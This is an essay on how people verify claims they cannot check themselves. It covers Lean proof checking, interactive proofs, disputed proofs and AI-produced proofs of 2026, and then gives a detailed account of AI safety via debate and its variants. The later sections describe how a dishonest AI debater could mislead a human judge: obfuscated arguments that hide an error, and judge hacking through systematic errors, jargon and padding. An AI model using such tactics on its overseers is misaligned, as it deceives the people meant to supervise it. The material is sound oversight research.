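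Raz's two neighbours had to accept the arbitrator's ruling because they had promised to. Two mathematicians who disagree about a Lean proof can each check it on their own computers, without trusting each other, the author or a referee. They still have to trust the computers and Lean's kernel, the program that checks the proof, and accept the axioms. A few mathematicians reject one of Lean's three axioms, which lets a proof pick an object from any non-empty collection, even when nobody can say how to pick it. But Lean can list the axioms each proof uses, so they can see exactly which theorems they have grounds to refuse.

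### Questioning a prover one does not trust

A proof checker goes through the whole proof. In the 1980s, Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs, which let a verifier check much less. As *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes them, a powerful prover makes a claim and a weaker verifier questions it before deciding whether to accept. The verifier has to allow for a prover who will say anything to win.

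Suppose Alice has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical. Bob is colour-blind and suspects that they are the same colour. He shows Alice one ball in each hand, then puts his hands behind his back and tosses a coin that she cannot see. If it lands heads, he swaps the balls. He brings them out again and asks her whether he swapped them.

Alice can always tell if the colours differ, but if they are the same she can only guess, and has a 1 in 2 chance of being right each round. A cheat therefore has a 1 in 2²⁰ (1 in 1,048,576) chance of passing 20 rounds.

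Bob ends up almost certain that the balls differ, though he still can't see the difference and doesn't know which one is red. Someone who watched a film of the test would have less reason to be convinced, since Alice and Bob might have agreed on the answers beforehand. Anyone who doubts the claim has to toss the coin themselves or trust the person who did.

The same trick works for mathematical objects. If Alice claims that two large networks have different structures, Bob can secretly choose one, scramble the labels on its points and ask her which one he chose. She can answer reliably only if her claim is true.

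Real provers also make honest mistakes. If Alice can tell the colours apart but misjudges one round in a hundred, she has only about an 82% chance of getting through 20 rounds without an error. Zhang and colleagues study this problem for a person who questions a language model and may also make mistakes. Their procedure rejects a claim after one failed check, so extra rounds catch more false claims but also reject more true ones. If Bob forgave one mistake, Alice would pass about 98% of the time, and a cheat would pass about once in 50,000 attempts.

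All this depends on a false claim having a known chance of failing each check. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an organizer who wants to know whether a conference schedule contains a conflict. If the schedule breaks one of 100 requirements, checking a requirement at random has a 1% chance of finding the conflict. After 100 random checks, the organizer would still have a 37% chance of having missed it, whereas checking each requirement once would be certain to find it.

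Much of the work in this field has therefore been to restate claims so that a lie about one part causes errors almost everywhere. Polynomials, which are expressions such as x³ + 2x − 5, are very useful for this. Two different polynomials with no power higher than 100 can agree for at most 100 values of x, so if a verifier picks x at random from a billion values, the chance that the two agree at that x is at most 1 in 10 million. Adi Shamir used this property in 1990 to show that a prover with enough computing power could convince a much weaker verifier of who would win from a given position in a game such as Hex, even on a board too large for anyone to write out the winning strategy.

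Nobody knows how to express a moral dispute like the abortion debate as a polynomial. Even for questions with definite answers, we often don't know how likely a false claim is to survive questioning. Zhang and colleagues had one language model question another about very hard exam problems, and the answers that survived without revision were more accurate for some pairs of models but not for others. AI debate adds a second prover, which tries to show that the first is wrong.

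### The Kepler conjecture

If argument compels assent anywhere, it should be in mathematics. Hobbes never accepted Wallis's refutations, but he was a poor geometer. More recently, some of the world's best mathematicians have been unable to agree on whether a claimed proof was valid.

In 1611, Johannes Kepler claimed that no arrangement of equal balls fills a larger share of space than the way greengrocers stack oranges, which fills about 74%. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, with about 250 pages of argument and three gigabytes of computer programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, appointed 12 referees. After about four years, their chairman reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not check all of the computer calculations. The editor told Hales that they had "run out of energy to devote to the problem." The journal still published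 the paper in 2005.

The referees believed the theorem and respected its author. But people usually read a proof to remove the last 1% of doubt, and this one was too long for reading to do that.

In 2003, Hales had started a project to write out the whole proof for proof checkers. He expected it to take 20 years, and it took 11. He and 21 co-authors published the result in 2017 as *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*. One group of inequalities alone took about 5,000 hours of processor time to check. While revising the original argument, Hales and his colleagues had also found errors in it, all of which they could repair. So the referees seem to have been right to believe the theorem and to hesitate about the proof.

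### The abc conjecture

Some proofs remain unresolved for reasons other than length. The abc conjecture concerns whole numbers that have no common factor and satisfy *a* + *b* = *c*. It compares *c* with the product of the primes that divide any of the three numbers, each counted once. For 3 + 125 = 128, these primes are 2, 3 and 5, and their product is 30. The product is usually larger than *c*, but here it is smaller, because 125 is 5³ and 128 is 2⁷. The conjecture is that such exceptions are rarely extreme, meaning that if the product is raised to any fixed power above 1, such as 1.01, *c* exceeds the result in only finitely many cases.

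Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted a proof of more than 500 pages in 2012. It relied on a theory so unlike anything else in the subject that few people could read it. The German number theorists Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week in Kyoto discussing it with him in March 2018 and came away convinced that one step, Corollary 3.12, had a gap that no small change could repair. Mochizuki's theory uses many copies of the same mathematical objects. Scholze and Stix argued that if one keeps careful track of how the copies correspond, the step establishes nothing. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood the theory and simplified away the distinctions on which his proof depends.

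This came close to van Inwagen's ideal debate. All three were brilliant and had plenty of time. They shared the rules of logic and much of mathematics, so by Fogelin's standard the disagreement should not have been deep. Still, each side left thinking the other had made a rather basic mistake.

Human arbiters have not helped much since. A journal published the proof in 2021, but Mochizuki was its chief editor. Although he took no part in the decision, publication changed few minds. In 2024, the mathematician Kirti Joshi offered an argument, based on related ideas, meant to fill the gap. Mochizuki and Scholze both rejected it. In 2025, Mochizuki endorsed translating his theory into Lean as perhaps the only way to free the question from social and political pressures. At that point, most number theorists outside his circle still considered his proof incomplete.

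Translating Mochizuki's argument into Lean would help because Lean requires an explicit definition of every copy and every correspondence between copies, the points on which the two sides misunderstand each other. A complete Lean proof with acceptable definitions would leave Scholze and Stix very little to object to. A failed attempt would be less conclusive, because Mochizuki's supporters could say that the translators had misunderstood him too.

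### The AI proofs of autumn 2026

Until recently, few people would have spent years translating a disputed proof just to settle an argument, but the work has become much faster. In November 2023, four mathematicians, including Timothy Gowers and Terence Tao, proved a conjecture about sets of numbers whose sums fall into patterns. According to Quanta Magazine's *‘A-Team’ of Math Proves a Critical Link Between Addition and Sets* (2023), Tao and a group of volunteers had a complete Lean version less than a month later. Gowers recalled that an early proof in the same field had been so hard to follow that nobody was absolutely sure it was right, which reduced its influence. In 2024, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London began a project lasting several years to formalize the proof of Fermat's last theorem. *Calabi-Yau at 50* recounts that Anthropic's Claude finished it in eleven days in 2026,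 with some 14 million lines of code.

By then, AI systems were also finding proofs. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that the standard equations for moving fluids can break down in a finite time. The company released the proof on 8 September with a Lean version that anyone could download, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. On 6 October, it released 722 more manuscripts. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *New Math from OpenAI* that OpenAI soon withdrew three of them, all from a group that had no Lean proofs.

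One of the October results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. It concerns long lists of equations, each with two unknowns, in which the value of one unknown fixes the value of the other. If all the equations can be true together, a solution is easy to find by guessing one value and following the consequences. The conjecture says that the problem becomes hard when even a few equations have to fail. If the unknowns have enough possible values, it is NP-hard even to distinguish lists in which 99% of the equations can hold together from lists in which at most 1% can. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that computer scientists think have none.

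Scott Aaronson, who proved the result about how quickly honest people can agree, writes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that his wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof of this conjecture since about 2009. She said that OpenAI's proof invents a completely new construction. The proof came with a Lean version, so she did not have to wonder for long whether it was right. Aaronson reports in *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz* (2026) that she still spent the next few weeks trying to understand it with Khot, several other colleagues and one of OpenAI's public models. By the end of October she could explain the proof at a whiteboard.

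The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how little an author's manner now matters. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* describes his note as sloppy and trollish. The note mentioned more than 250,000 pages, which he later called a joke, and he cheerfully admitted that his Lean code was full of garbage. Outsiders ran the code, confirmed that it proved the theorem, and cut it first to 300,000 lines and then to 76,000.

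At about the same time, the president of the American Mathematical Society announced that a man working alone had nearly finished his own proof. This announcement came from a far more respectable source, but the paper still had gaps, and people had less success checking it. A human referee might well have made the mistake of reading this paper first because of its source.

### Whether the statement says what was meant

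A proof checker establishes that a proof supports its formal statement. People still have to decide whether that statement means what they think it means, and Leibniz's numbers had the same problem.

Yang–Mills theory describes, among other things, the force that holds atomic nuclei together. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar Millennium Prize problems is to prove that a quantum version of the theory exists mathematically and that its lightest particles have mass. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof of the first part. It gave the material to five outside physicists, including Arthur Jaffe, who co-wrote the official description of the problem with Edward Witten, and the Nobel laureate David Gross.

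Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) accepted the result in November in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*. They checked that the Lean code, about a million lines long, matched the problem (Mint, *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*). They said that "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page version in ordinary language. Hales's referees had run out of energy trying to check every step, whereas the Yang–Mills committee could rely on Lean to check the steps and concentrate on the theorem's statement.

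Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, objects to this part of their work. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he argues that OpenAI proved only "weak existence". He quotes a passage from *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory* in which Jaffe and Witten exclude this as a solution unless the proof also establishes certain properties of the theory. Roughly, a weak existence proof takes better and better approximations to the theory and shows that some of them must approach a limit, but it establishes little about that limit. Similarly, any infinite list of numbers between 0 and 1 contains a sequence that approaches a limit, and one can know this without knowing what the limit is.

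Woit and the committee disagree about whether the theorem deserves to count as half of the prize problem, not about whether it is true. No program can settle that disagreement, although the clause Woit quotes seems to count against the committee's description. The Clay Mathematics Institute will have to decide about the prize itself, as the kind of arbiter Hobbes would have recommended.

Formal statements can also be wrong in less subtle ways. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a public collection of the prize problems written as Lean code, includes a version of the Yang–Mills problem. According to the collection's notes, a two-dimensional toy model is enough to satisfy it. Until September 2026, the code also contained a contradictory condition, so no theory could have met it. Lean's kernel would have accepted a "solution" to that version, but it would not have convinced anyone that the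 prize problem was solved.

A correct Lean proof may also prove something different from the paper published alongside it. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the two for the Navier–Stokes result, and *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) reports that they don't match. In Lemma 8.6, for example, the Lean code proves a weaker statement than the paper does, and in a different way. The Lean check therefore doesn't guarantee that the written proof is right. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the theorem holds, but mathematicians who study the paper to learn why it is true can't rely on Lean to catch the paper's mistakes.

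The choice of axioms raises a similar problem. The usual axioms neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis, which concerns the sizes of infinite sets. Two people who disagree about it could each add an axiom that favours their own side and get a flawless proof, much as Sextus argued that anyone who starts from an unproved assumption can be met by an opponent who assumes the opposite.

Outside mathematics, people have to check more themselves. *A gauge-invariant measure for lattice chiral fermions* (2026), a physics paper with a full Lean check, warns that Lean is not the final word in physics, because an argument can go wrong in many ways even when its conclusion follows from its assumptions. For example, the assumptions may not describe the world.

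### Credit, importance and understanding

In the autumn of 2026, mathematicians argued more about credit than about whether the proofs were correct. A file of Lean code lists every theorem it uses, but not who first thought of using them. The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and the committee that accepted it also said that the earlier human work had not received proper credit. Scientific American reported a similar complaint about a result in group theory, where OpenAI's mathematicians had tried to credit recent work by others in their paper, but the press release seemed to ignore that work. OpenAI now says that it wants no academic credit for its models. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* explains that the company has asked groups of outside experts to make sure that earlier researchers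 are credited.

People also have to judge how much a result matters, and they could disagree about that even after running the same code. Witten called the Yang–Mills proof a very important milestone, but thought it unlikely to change how physicists work. Woit considers it a publicity stunt.

Many mathematicians also want to understand why a theorem is true. *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture* (2026) argues that mathematics will be better off if people write formal proofs to illuminate every step than if they merely obtain code that certifies the last line. In a comment that Woit quotes in *End of Civilization News*, Scholze says the goal of mathematical research is human understanding.

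Descartes thought that people cannot help believing what they see with perfect clarity. A short proof usually compels belief in this way, but nobody sees a million lines of Lean that clearly. Henry Yuen, a computer scientist who spent part of his doctorate on a problem that OpenAI's model solved in the summer of 2026, describes his mixed feelings about the result in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (Yuen, 2026). He accepted the proof because Lean had checked it, before he had digested the argument. That was an excellent reason, arguably better than a referee's opinion, but it was the kind of reason people have for trusting a scale. He would have had the same reason to believe a theorem he could not follow at all.

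## Debate before a weaker judge: the procedure and what is proved about it

Lean can check few of the answers that people want from AI systems. Nobody knows how to state formally that a research paper draws a reasonable conclusion or that a new program does what its users need, and even an expert may not be able to tell by reading the paper or the code. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two AI systems argue about such questions in front of a human judge.

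The debaters, whom Irving and colleagues call Alice and Bob, see a question and each give an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge, who might be told to choose whoever said the most useful true thing, reads the exchange and picks a winner. One debater's gain is the other's loss. Developers would train both to win, for instance by having a system debate copies of itself, as Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go by playing itself. After training, the developers could ask for an answer without holding a debate.

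Alice and Bob don't have to agree at the end, because only the judge's decision counts. The method succeeds if the judge sides with the debater who is right. Irving and colleagues base their hopes for the method on the claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. They say only experiments can show whether this holds in a particular setting, though they offer some theoretical reasons to expect it.

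"AI safety via debate" gives an example in which somebody asks where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. They stop when one of them has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. If Alice switched to Hawaii halfway through, she should lose, because she would be admitting that Bali beats Alaska.

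The judge follows a single line of argument, assuming that each debater would have chosen a different line if it had been stronger. The debaters don't list all the advantages of Alaska and Bali, so the judge doesn't have to add them up. Socrates feared that judges of long speeches would have to do this.

### Adding up 1,024 numbers

A simple case shows why one line can be enough. Suppose the judge has time to look at only one number in a list of 1,024. Alice says the numbers add up to 51,300, and Bob says they don't.

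Alice must now give the sum of the first 512 numbers and the sum of the last 512. She says 25,100 and 26,200, and the judge checks that these add up to 51,300. If her total is wrong, at least one of the two sums must be wrong, and Bob picks a wrong one. Alice splits it into two sums of 256 numbers each, Bob picks again, and so on. After ten splits, only one number is left, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Alice has already given a value for it, and the judge looks up the actual number.

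If Alice lied about the total, Bob can pick a false sum every time, and she ends up defending a false number. If she told the truth, she can always give true sums, and whichever ones Bob picks, the last number will match what she said. So the debater who was right wins, and the judge only does ten additions and looks at one number.

Bob refutes Alice using her own statements, much as Socrates refuted Polus. But Bob also has to say which statement is false, and the judge eventually finds out whether he chose correctly.

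The judge relies mostly on Bob's choices to find a wrong number. If only one number were wrong and the judge picked the halves at random, the judge would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching it. The judge must also be able to look at the list. As Irving and colleagues point out, two debaters cannot usefully argue about how a coin landed if nobody ever reveals the coin. People who heard a chatbot's invented chemical tests for aircraft trails were in roughly the position of a judge who never sees the coin.

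A judge with a computer could add 1,024 numbers without the debaters' help, so Irving and colleagues use a harder example, counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below 2¹⁰⁰⁰. No computer could test every number in that range. But Alice can give separate counts for the two halves of the range, Bob can pick a false one, and after 1,000 such splits they are arguing about whether a single number is prime, which a computer can test quickly.

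### From checking answers to PSPACE

Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them, to describe which questions debate could settle. They replace the human judge with a program whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube.

On its own, such a judge can answer only the questions it can work out in that time, a class called P. With one adviser, it can also answer questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, a class called NP. For example, it might be unable to draw up a school timetable without clashes, but it could check one that Alice drew up.

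Checking that Alice's timetable is the best possible is harder, because this is a claim about every other timetable. For this the judge needs Bob, who can produce a better timetable if one exists. The judge then only has to compare the two. Each further reply lets the judge check more complicated claims, such as that a player in a board game has a move that wins whatever the opponent plays next.

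If the number of replies can grow with the length of the question, ideal debate can solve every problem in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve, however long it takes, using memory limited to a fixed power of the question's length. They include perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on the number of moves. Computer scientists have long believed that PSPACE contains many problems outside P and NP.

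Memory is the limit because the debaters can split a long calculation in the same way as a long list. Suppose a computer has 1,000 bits of memory, each of them 0 or 1. The memory can have at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different contents. If the same contents came up twice, the computer would loop forever, so a calculation that ends must do so within 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps. Alice states what the memory holds halfway through and at the end, and Bob says which half contains a mistake. After 1,000 splits, they disagree about a single step. The judge reads the memory before and after that step, which takes only 2,000 bits, and checks whether the step follows the rules.

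The calculation can therefore be far too long for anyone to carry out, but its memory must be small enough for the judge to read. Debate also can't settle problems outside PSPACE, because a computer with limited memory could work out who would win a debate by going through all the possible debates one at a time and reusing the same memory for each.

Shamir's method for a single prover can settle the same range of problems, but it relies on polynomials, and nobody can write a polynomial for a person's opinion of a holiday. Debate needs only a judge who answers questions, however he arrives at his answers. In *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), Chen, Kalai and Xi look for a middle way, using a single prover for calculations that consult human judgement.

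Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy and do not expect any real AI system to solve every problem in PSPACE. The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and never miss a mistake.

### How little the judge has to read

A judge's time is limited, so it matters how much of a debate he has to read. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) describe a calculation as a circuit, a network of gates that each take in two bits and put out one. An AND gate, for example, puts out 1 only if both its inputs are 1. They proved that for a circuit with *s* gates, the judge has to read at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits. This is about 23 bits for a million gates, and doubling the size of the circuit adds only one more.

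The proof uses what Brown-Cohen and colleagues call cross-examination. Suppose Alice claims that the circuit's final output is 0 and Bob claims it is 1.

1. Alice writes down the output of every gate.
2. Bob names a gate whose output does not follow from its two inputs. If Alice has written 1 for the final gate, he can name that one.
3. The judge reads the number of the gate Bob has named. Twenty bits are enough to number a million gates.
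4. The judge then reads three more bits, which are Alice's output for that gate and its two inputs, and checks whether they fit together.

If the output really is 1, Alice can't reach 0 without making a mistake at some gate, because evaluating every gate correctly would give 1. Bob names that gate and wins. If the output really is 0, Alice writes down the true values, and Bob has no mistake to name.

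Cross-examination lengthens Alice's side of the debate but shortens the judge's part. Alice writes a million bits here, and the judge ignores nearly all of them, whereas in the debate about 1,024 numbers she revealed her calculation a little at a time and the judge followed each stage.

No method could do much better. If the answer depends on every one of a million bits in the question, the judge must read at least about 20 bits. He reads one bit at a time and chooses the next based on what he has read so far. With fewer than 20 readings, all the paths he might take would together miss at least one bit of the question. Changing that bit would sometimes change the right answer but never his verdict, so he would sometimes be wrong.

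Brown-Cohen and colleagues also apply cross-examination to the judge's own work. Alice can write out the steps of any procedure the judge would have used to decide a debate, and Bob can point to a wrong one. The researchers conclude that the judge can decide any question that ideal debate can decide by reading a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length.

This is encouraging, but 23 bits of a circuit are easier to judge than 23 words of a real argument. An AND gate has an exact definition, and the judge knows how the gates are connected. Someone judging a claim about economics would usually have to read a lot just to understand what a disputed step meant.

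Bob also has to find the faulty gate, which he can do by evaluating the circuit himself. That takes no more work than Alice did, but in many other arguments a mistake is much harder to find than to make.

### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described their tests of debate with people as both debaters and judges. They fixed several problems by changing the rules, but they had no solution to what they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater could often produce an argument so complicated that its fatal error was very hard to locate.

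Suppose Alice argues for a false conclusion in 100 steps, all of which must be true for the argument to hold. Exactly one step is false, and nobody can tell which, including Alice. Bob knows that the conclusion is false, so he knows that there must be a false step, but he has to challenge a particular one. He can only guess, so his chance of picking the false step is 1 in 100. If Alice can defend that step with another 100 steps, among which the mistake is equally hard to find, Bob's chance of guessing right both times is 1 in 10,000.

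Bob could tell the judge that there is a mistake somewhere, which is more or less what Callicles told Socrates. But a dishonest Bob would say the same about a true argument. If the judge always believes this claim, an honest Alice can never win, but if the judge never believes it, a dishonest Alice wins 99 times out of 100.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example from arithmetic, which they credit to Barnes. People can show that a number is not prime without finding what divides it. If *p* is a prime other than 2, dividing 2ᵖ⁻¹ by *p* leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2¹⁴ (16,384) by 15 leaves a remainder of 4, which shows that 15 is not prime without identifying 3 or 5 as factors. A refined version of the test works quickly on numbers with hundreds of digits. But nobody has published a fast way for ordinary computers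 to factor such numbers, and a widely used form of encryption depends on factoring being difficult.

Alice takes a huge number that is the product of two secret primes and claims that it is prime. If she were right, no whole number from 2 to its square root would divide it. She splits this range into 100 intervals and claims that each contains no factor. One of these 100 claims is false. Bob can run a primality test and be practically certain that a factor exists, but he can't find out which interval contains it.

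In this case, Bob could show the judge the test. He couldn't do that if he knew something only because training had given him a good sense of it, as an experienced doctor may recognize an illness without being able to explain how. Barnes and Christiano took this kind of knowledge seriously because they wanted a method that would let people learn anything an AI system knows.

Obfuscated arguments are counterexamples to the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Alice can divide a range into 100 intervals with very little effort, while Bob might need longer than the age of the universe to find the factor.

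### Writing out the whole argument

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras found a way to exclude such arguments. Alice has to write out her whole argument in steps small enough for a person to judge. Bob names a faulty step, and the judge rules on it. The method is doubly efficient because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. An honest debater needs to do little more than solve the problem, and a person has to answer only a fixed number of questions, however long the argument is.

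Alice can no longer hide a mistake, because Bob can check every step himself. For example, she could not claim that an interval of 10¹⁰⁰ numbers contains no factor, because she would have to write out a division for each number.

The drawback is that honest arguments have to be just as complete. Suppose a claim rests on ten smaller claims, each of those on ten more, and so on for six levels. If Alice and Bob follow a single line of argument, she states ten claims at each level, or 60 in all. In doubly-efficient debate, she has to write out all one million claims at the lowest level.

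Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this to reviewing a large change to a computer program. Normally a reviewer questions one function, the programmer defends it, and they look more closely at whatever is still in doubt. In doubly-efficient debate, the programmer must explain in advance how and why every part works, thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism. This would be a huge amount of work for a large program, and perhaps nobody knows how to do it for a judgement based on experience.

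### Prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate goes back to following a single line of argument, but changes who has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true, without having to say which of them is false. Alice then has to show that one of his estimates is wrong.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
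2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into smaller ones.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. A computer draws a set of answers at random according to Bob's probabilities and works out whether the main claim would be true if those answers were right.
5. Alice gains or loses points according to how well the result fits what she said about Bob's estimate. If he had said 20%, she had said that this was too low, and the result is "true", she gains 0.8. If it is "false", she loses 0.2.
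6. Alice picks one of the smaller claims, and they repeat the process with that. At the lowest level, a human judge decides whether the claim is true.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The points are worth more at each lower level, so if Bob covers up one bad estimate with another, he loses more when Alice exposes him. At the start, Alice also gets a small reward if her answer matches a random draw from Bob's first estimate. If his estimates are good, she earns this reward most often by answering truthfully.

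Bob now has a good reply to the obfuscated argument with 100 steps. He says that the conclusion is false, exactly one step is false, and each step has a 1% chance of being the false one. These estimates are consistent, so Alice gains nothing from the random draw. The step she picks to argue about is almost certainly true, and Bob gave it a 99% chance of being true. His estimate is off by only one percentage point, so correcting it gains her very little. If she hides the mistake again at the next level, his error shrinks to a hundredth of a percentage point.

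But a dishonest Bob could say the same about a true argument with 100 steps. His estimate for each step would again be off by only one point, so an honest Alice could gain very little by correcting any one estimate, even though he would be completely wrong about the conclusion. The procedure cannot distinguish the two cases, and it rejects both arguments.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each step has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong. For an argument in which 100 steps all have to be true, ρ is 100. If exactly one of those steps is wrong, and each is equally likely to be the wrong one, then each step has only a 1% chance of being wrong but the conclusion is certainly false.

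An argument from many pieces of evidence can be much more stable. Suppose 66 of the 99 studies of a drug show that it works, and Alice claims that most of the studies do. At least 17 of the 66, about a quarter, would have to be wrong to overturn her conclusion, so ρ is about 4. To make the conclusion look false, Bob has to give estimates for these studies that are wrong by about 26 percentage points on average. An honest Alice can find such a large error and profit from it.

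Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees. The first, completeness, applies when a problem has *d* levels and Alice can divide it into stable arguments whose smaller claims she can answer correctly. It guarantees her an average payoff of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has. The second, soundness, protects the judge against a dishonest Alice. Whatever she does, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average payoff to at most 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error. Developers could therefore judge Alice's honesty from her score, because if it is close to 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, she must be answering nearly all the questions correctly.

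Soundness doesn't depend on stability, so a dishonest Alice can't get around it by choosing a fragile argument. But an honest Alice may lose if her only argument is fragile. Mathematical proofs are usually fragile because one false step ruins them, though people can use Lean to check them. The stability requirement suits conclusions that rest on several independent kinds of evidence, like Peirce's three ways of measuring the speed of light.

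The soundness guarantee is less practical than it seems. Bob is supposed to need only somewhat more computing power than Alice, but the proof gives him an amount proportional to 2 to the power of 3*q*, where *q* is the number of smaller claims she makes at each level. With ten claims, that factor is about a billion. This is an upper limit, and a trained system might need far less, but the theorem does not guarantee this. Bob also has to find his strategy by practising against Alice until she cannot tell his estimates from the truth. His strategy therefore depends on hers, and it works on average over many questions, not necessarily on each one.

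The main theorem was also wrong at first. In the June 2025 version, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras defined stability using conditional probabilities, the chance that one claim is true given what is true of the others. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found that the proof failed. They repaired it by using the probability of each claim taken separately, and became co-authors on the corrected version, dated July 2026.

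### Challenging a claim at random

In October 2026, the same three researchers and Brown-Cohen published a simpler procedure for the same kind of problem in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Bob no longer estimates anything. Alice breaks her claim into smaller ones and says which of them are true. If Bob can show that her conclusion is too sensitive to mistakes in a few of them, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks one at random, and the debate continues with that claim.

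If Alice says 66 of the 99 studies support the drug and her conclusion is false, at least 17 of those 66 claims must be false, so Bob has about a 1 in 4 chance of picking a false one. If she says only 50 of the 99 support it, one false claim could overturn the majority. Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it, so he objects, and she loses. In more complicated arguments, some claims matter more than others, and Bob calculates how often to pick each.

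Bob needs to know only how the conclusion depends on the claims, not which ones are false. Picking a step at random failed against the obfuscated argument because 99 of its 100 steps were true. The new rules don't allow Alice to use an argument that a single false step could overturn.

Bob's chance of catching a lie still shrinks with each level. If he has a 1 in 4 chance at each of five levels, he catches Alice in only 1 debate out of 1,024. The developers would have to hold about 4,700 debates on the same question to have a 99% chance of catching her, and each might end with a question for a person. That is much more work than reading 23 bits, but Brown-Cohen's result on cross-examination assumed that Bob could find any mistake. It is also far less work than checking all 99⁵ (about 9.5 billion) claims at the bottom.

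The new procedure has two other advantages over prover-estimator debate. It works for each individual question rather than only on average. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does, which Li and colleagues expect to make training more stable.

They also prove that no procedure can do much better if it treats the judge as a black box that only answers questions. When every way of dividing a problem has a sensitivity of at least ρ at each of *d* levels, the judge must answer a number of questions roughly proportional to ρᵈ. A better method would have to use some knowledge of how people make judgements.

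### A judge who is wrong about small questions

All these theorems assume that the judge correctly answers the small question at the end. If he doesn't, debate can make things worse.

Suppose Alice has added the 1,024 numbers correctly, but one of them is a handwritten 7 that the judge always reads as a 1. A dishonest Bob disputes her total. At each split, he picks the half that contains the 7, and after ten splits the judge looks at the 7 and rules against Alice. The judge reads 1,023 of the 1,024 numbers correctly, yet gets every such debate wrong. Because Bob chooses which half to examine, he can lead the judge to a lie by Alice, but also to a number the judge misreads.

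If the judge only occasionally misread a number when tired, Bob could not plan for it, and repeating the debate would usually correct the result. Systematic errors, which the judge makes every time he meets the same question, are more dangerous. A system trained on thousands of a judge's verdicts may learn which questions cause them.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, sets out what would have to be true for developers to rely on debate. It lists good human input separately from a solution to obfuscated arguments, so even a perfect version of prover-estimator debate would leave open the problem of getting good human input. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) discusses how a debate procedure might make up for some kinds of systematic error.

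In a comment, Irving explains why the procedure is not enough on its own. He describes debate as a quick way of evaluating an enormous calculation in which people answer all the small questions. If people are biased, the full calculation may already give the wrong result, and a debate that reproduces it perfectly will be wrong too. His example is AI safety research, which many organizations plan to hand over to AI systems that they supervise with methods such as debate. People love to be optimistic about new safety schemes, so their errors on this subject are probably all in the same direction.

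In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list biased and context-sensitive judgement among five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI, and complain that researchers have hardly studied it. Some evidence suggests that the problem affects debates. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that tricks such as jargon and padding moved judges' verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them.

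In *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026), Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata gave the name "judge hacking" to the danger that a debater wins by exploiting a judge's systematic errors instead of by being right. An obvious defence is to use a jury. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Voudouris, Witte and Akata raise four open questions about designing one: how far to trust jurors' confidence, how different the jurors should be from one another, whether they should discuss the case, and whether to mix people with AI systems.

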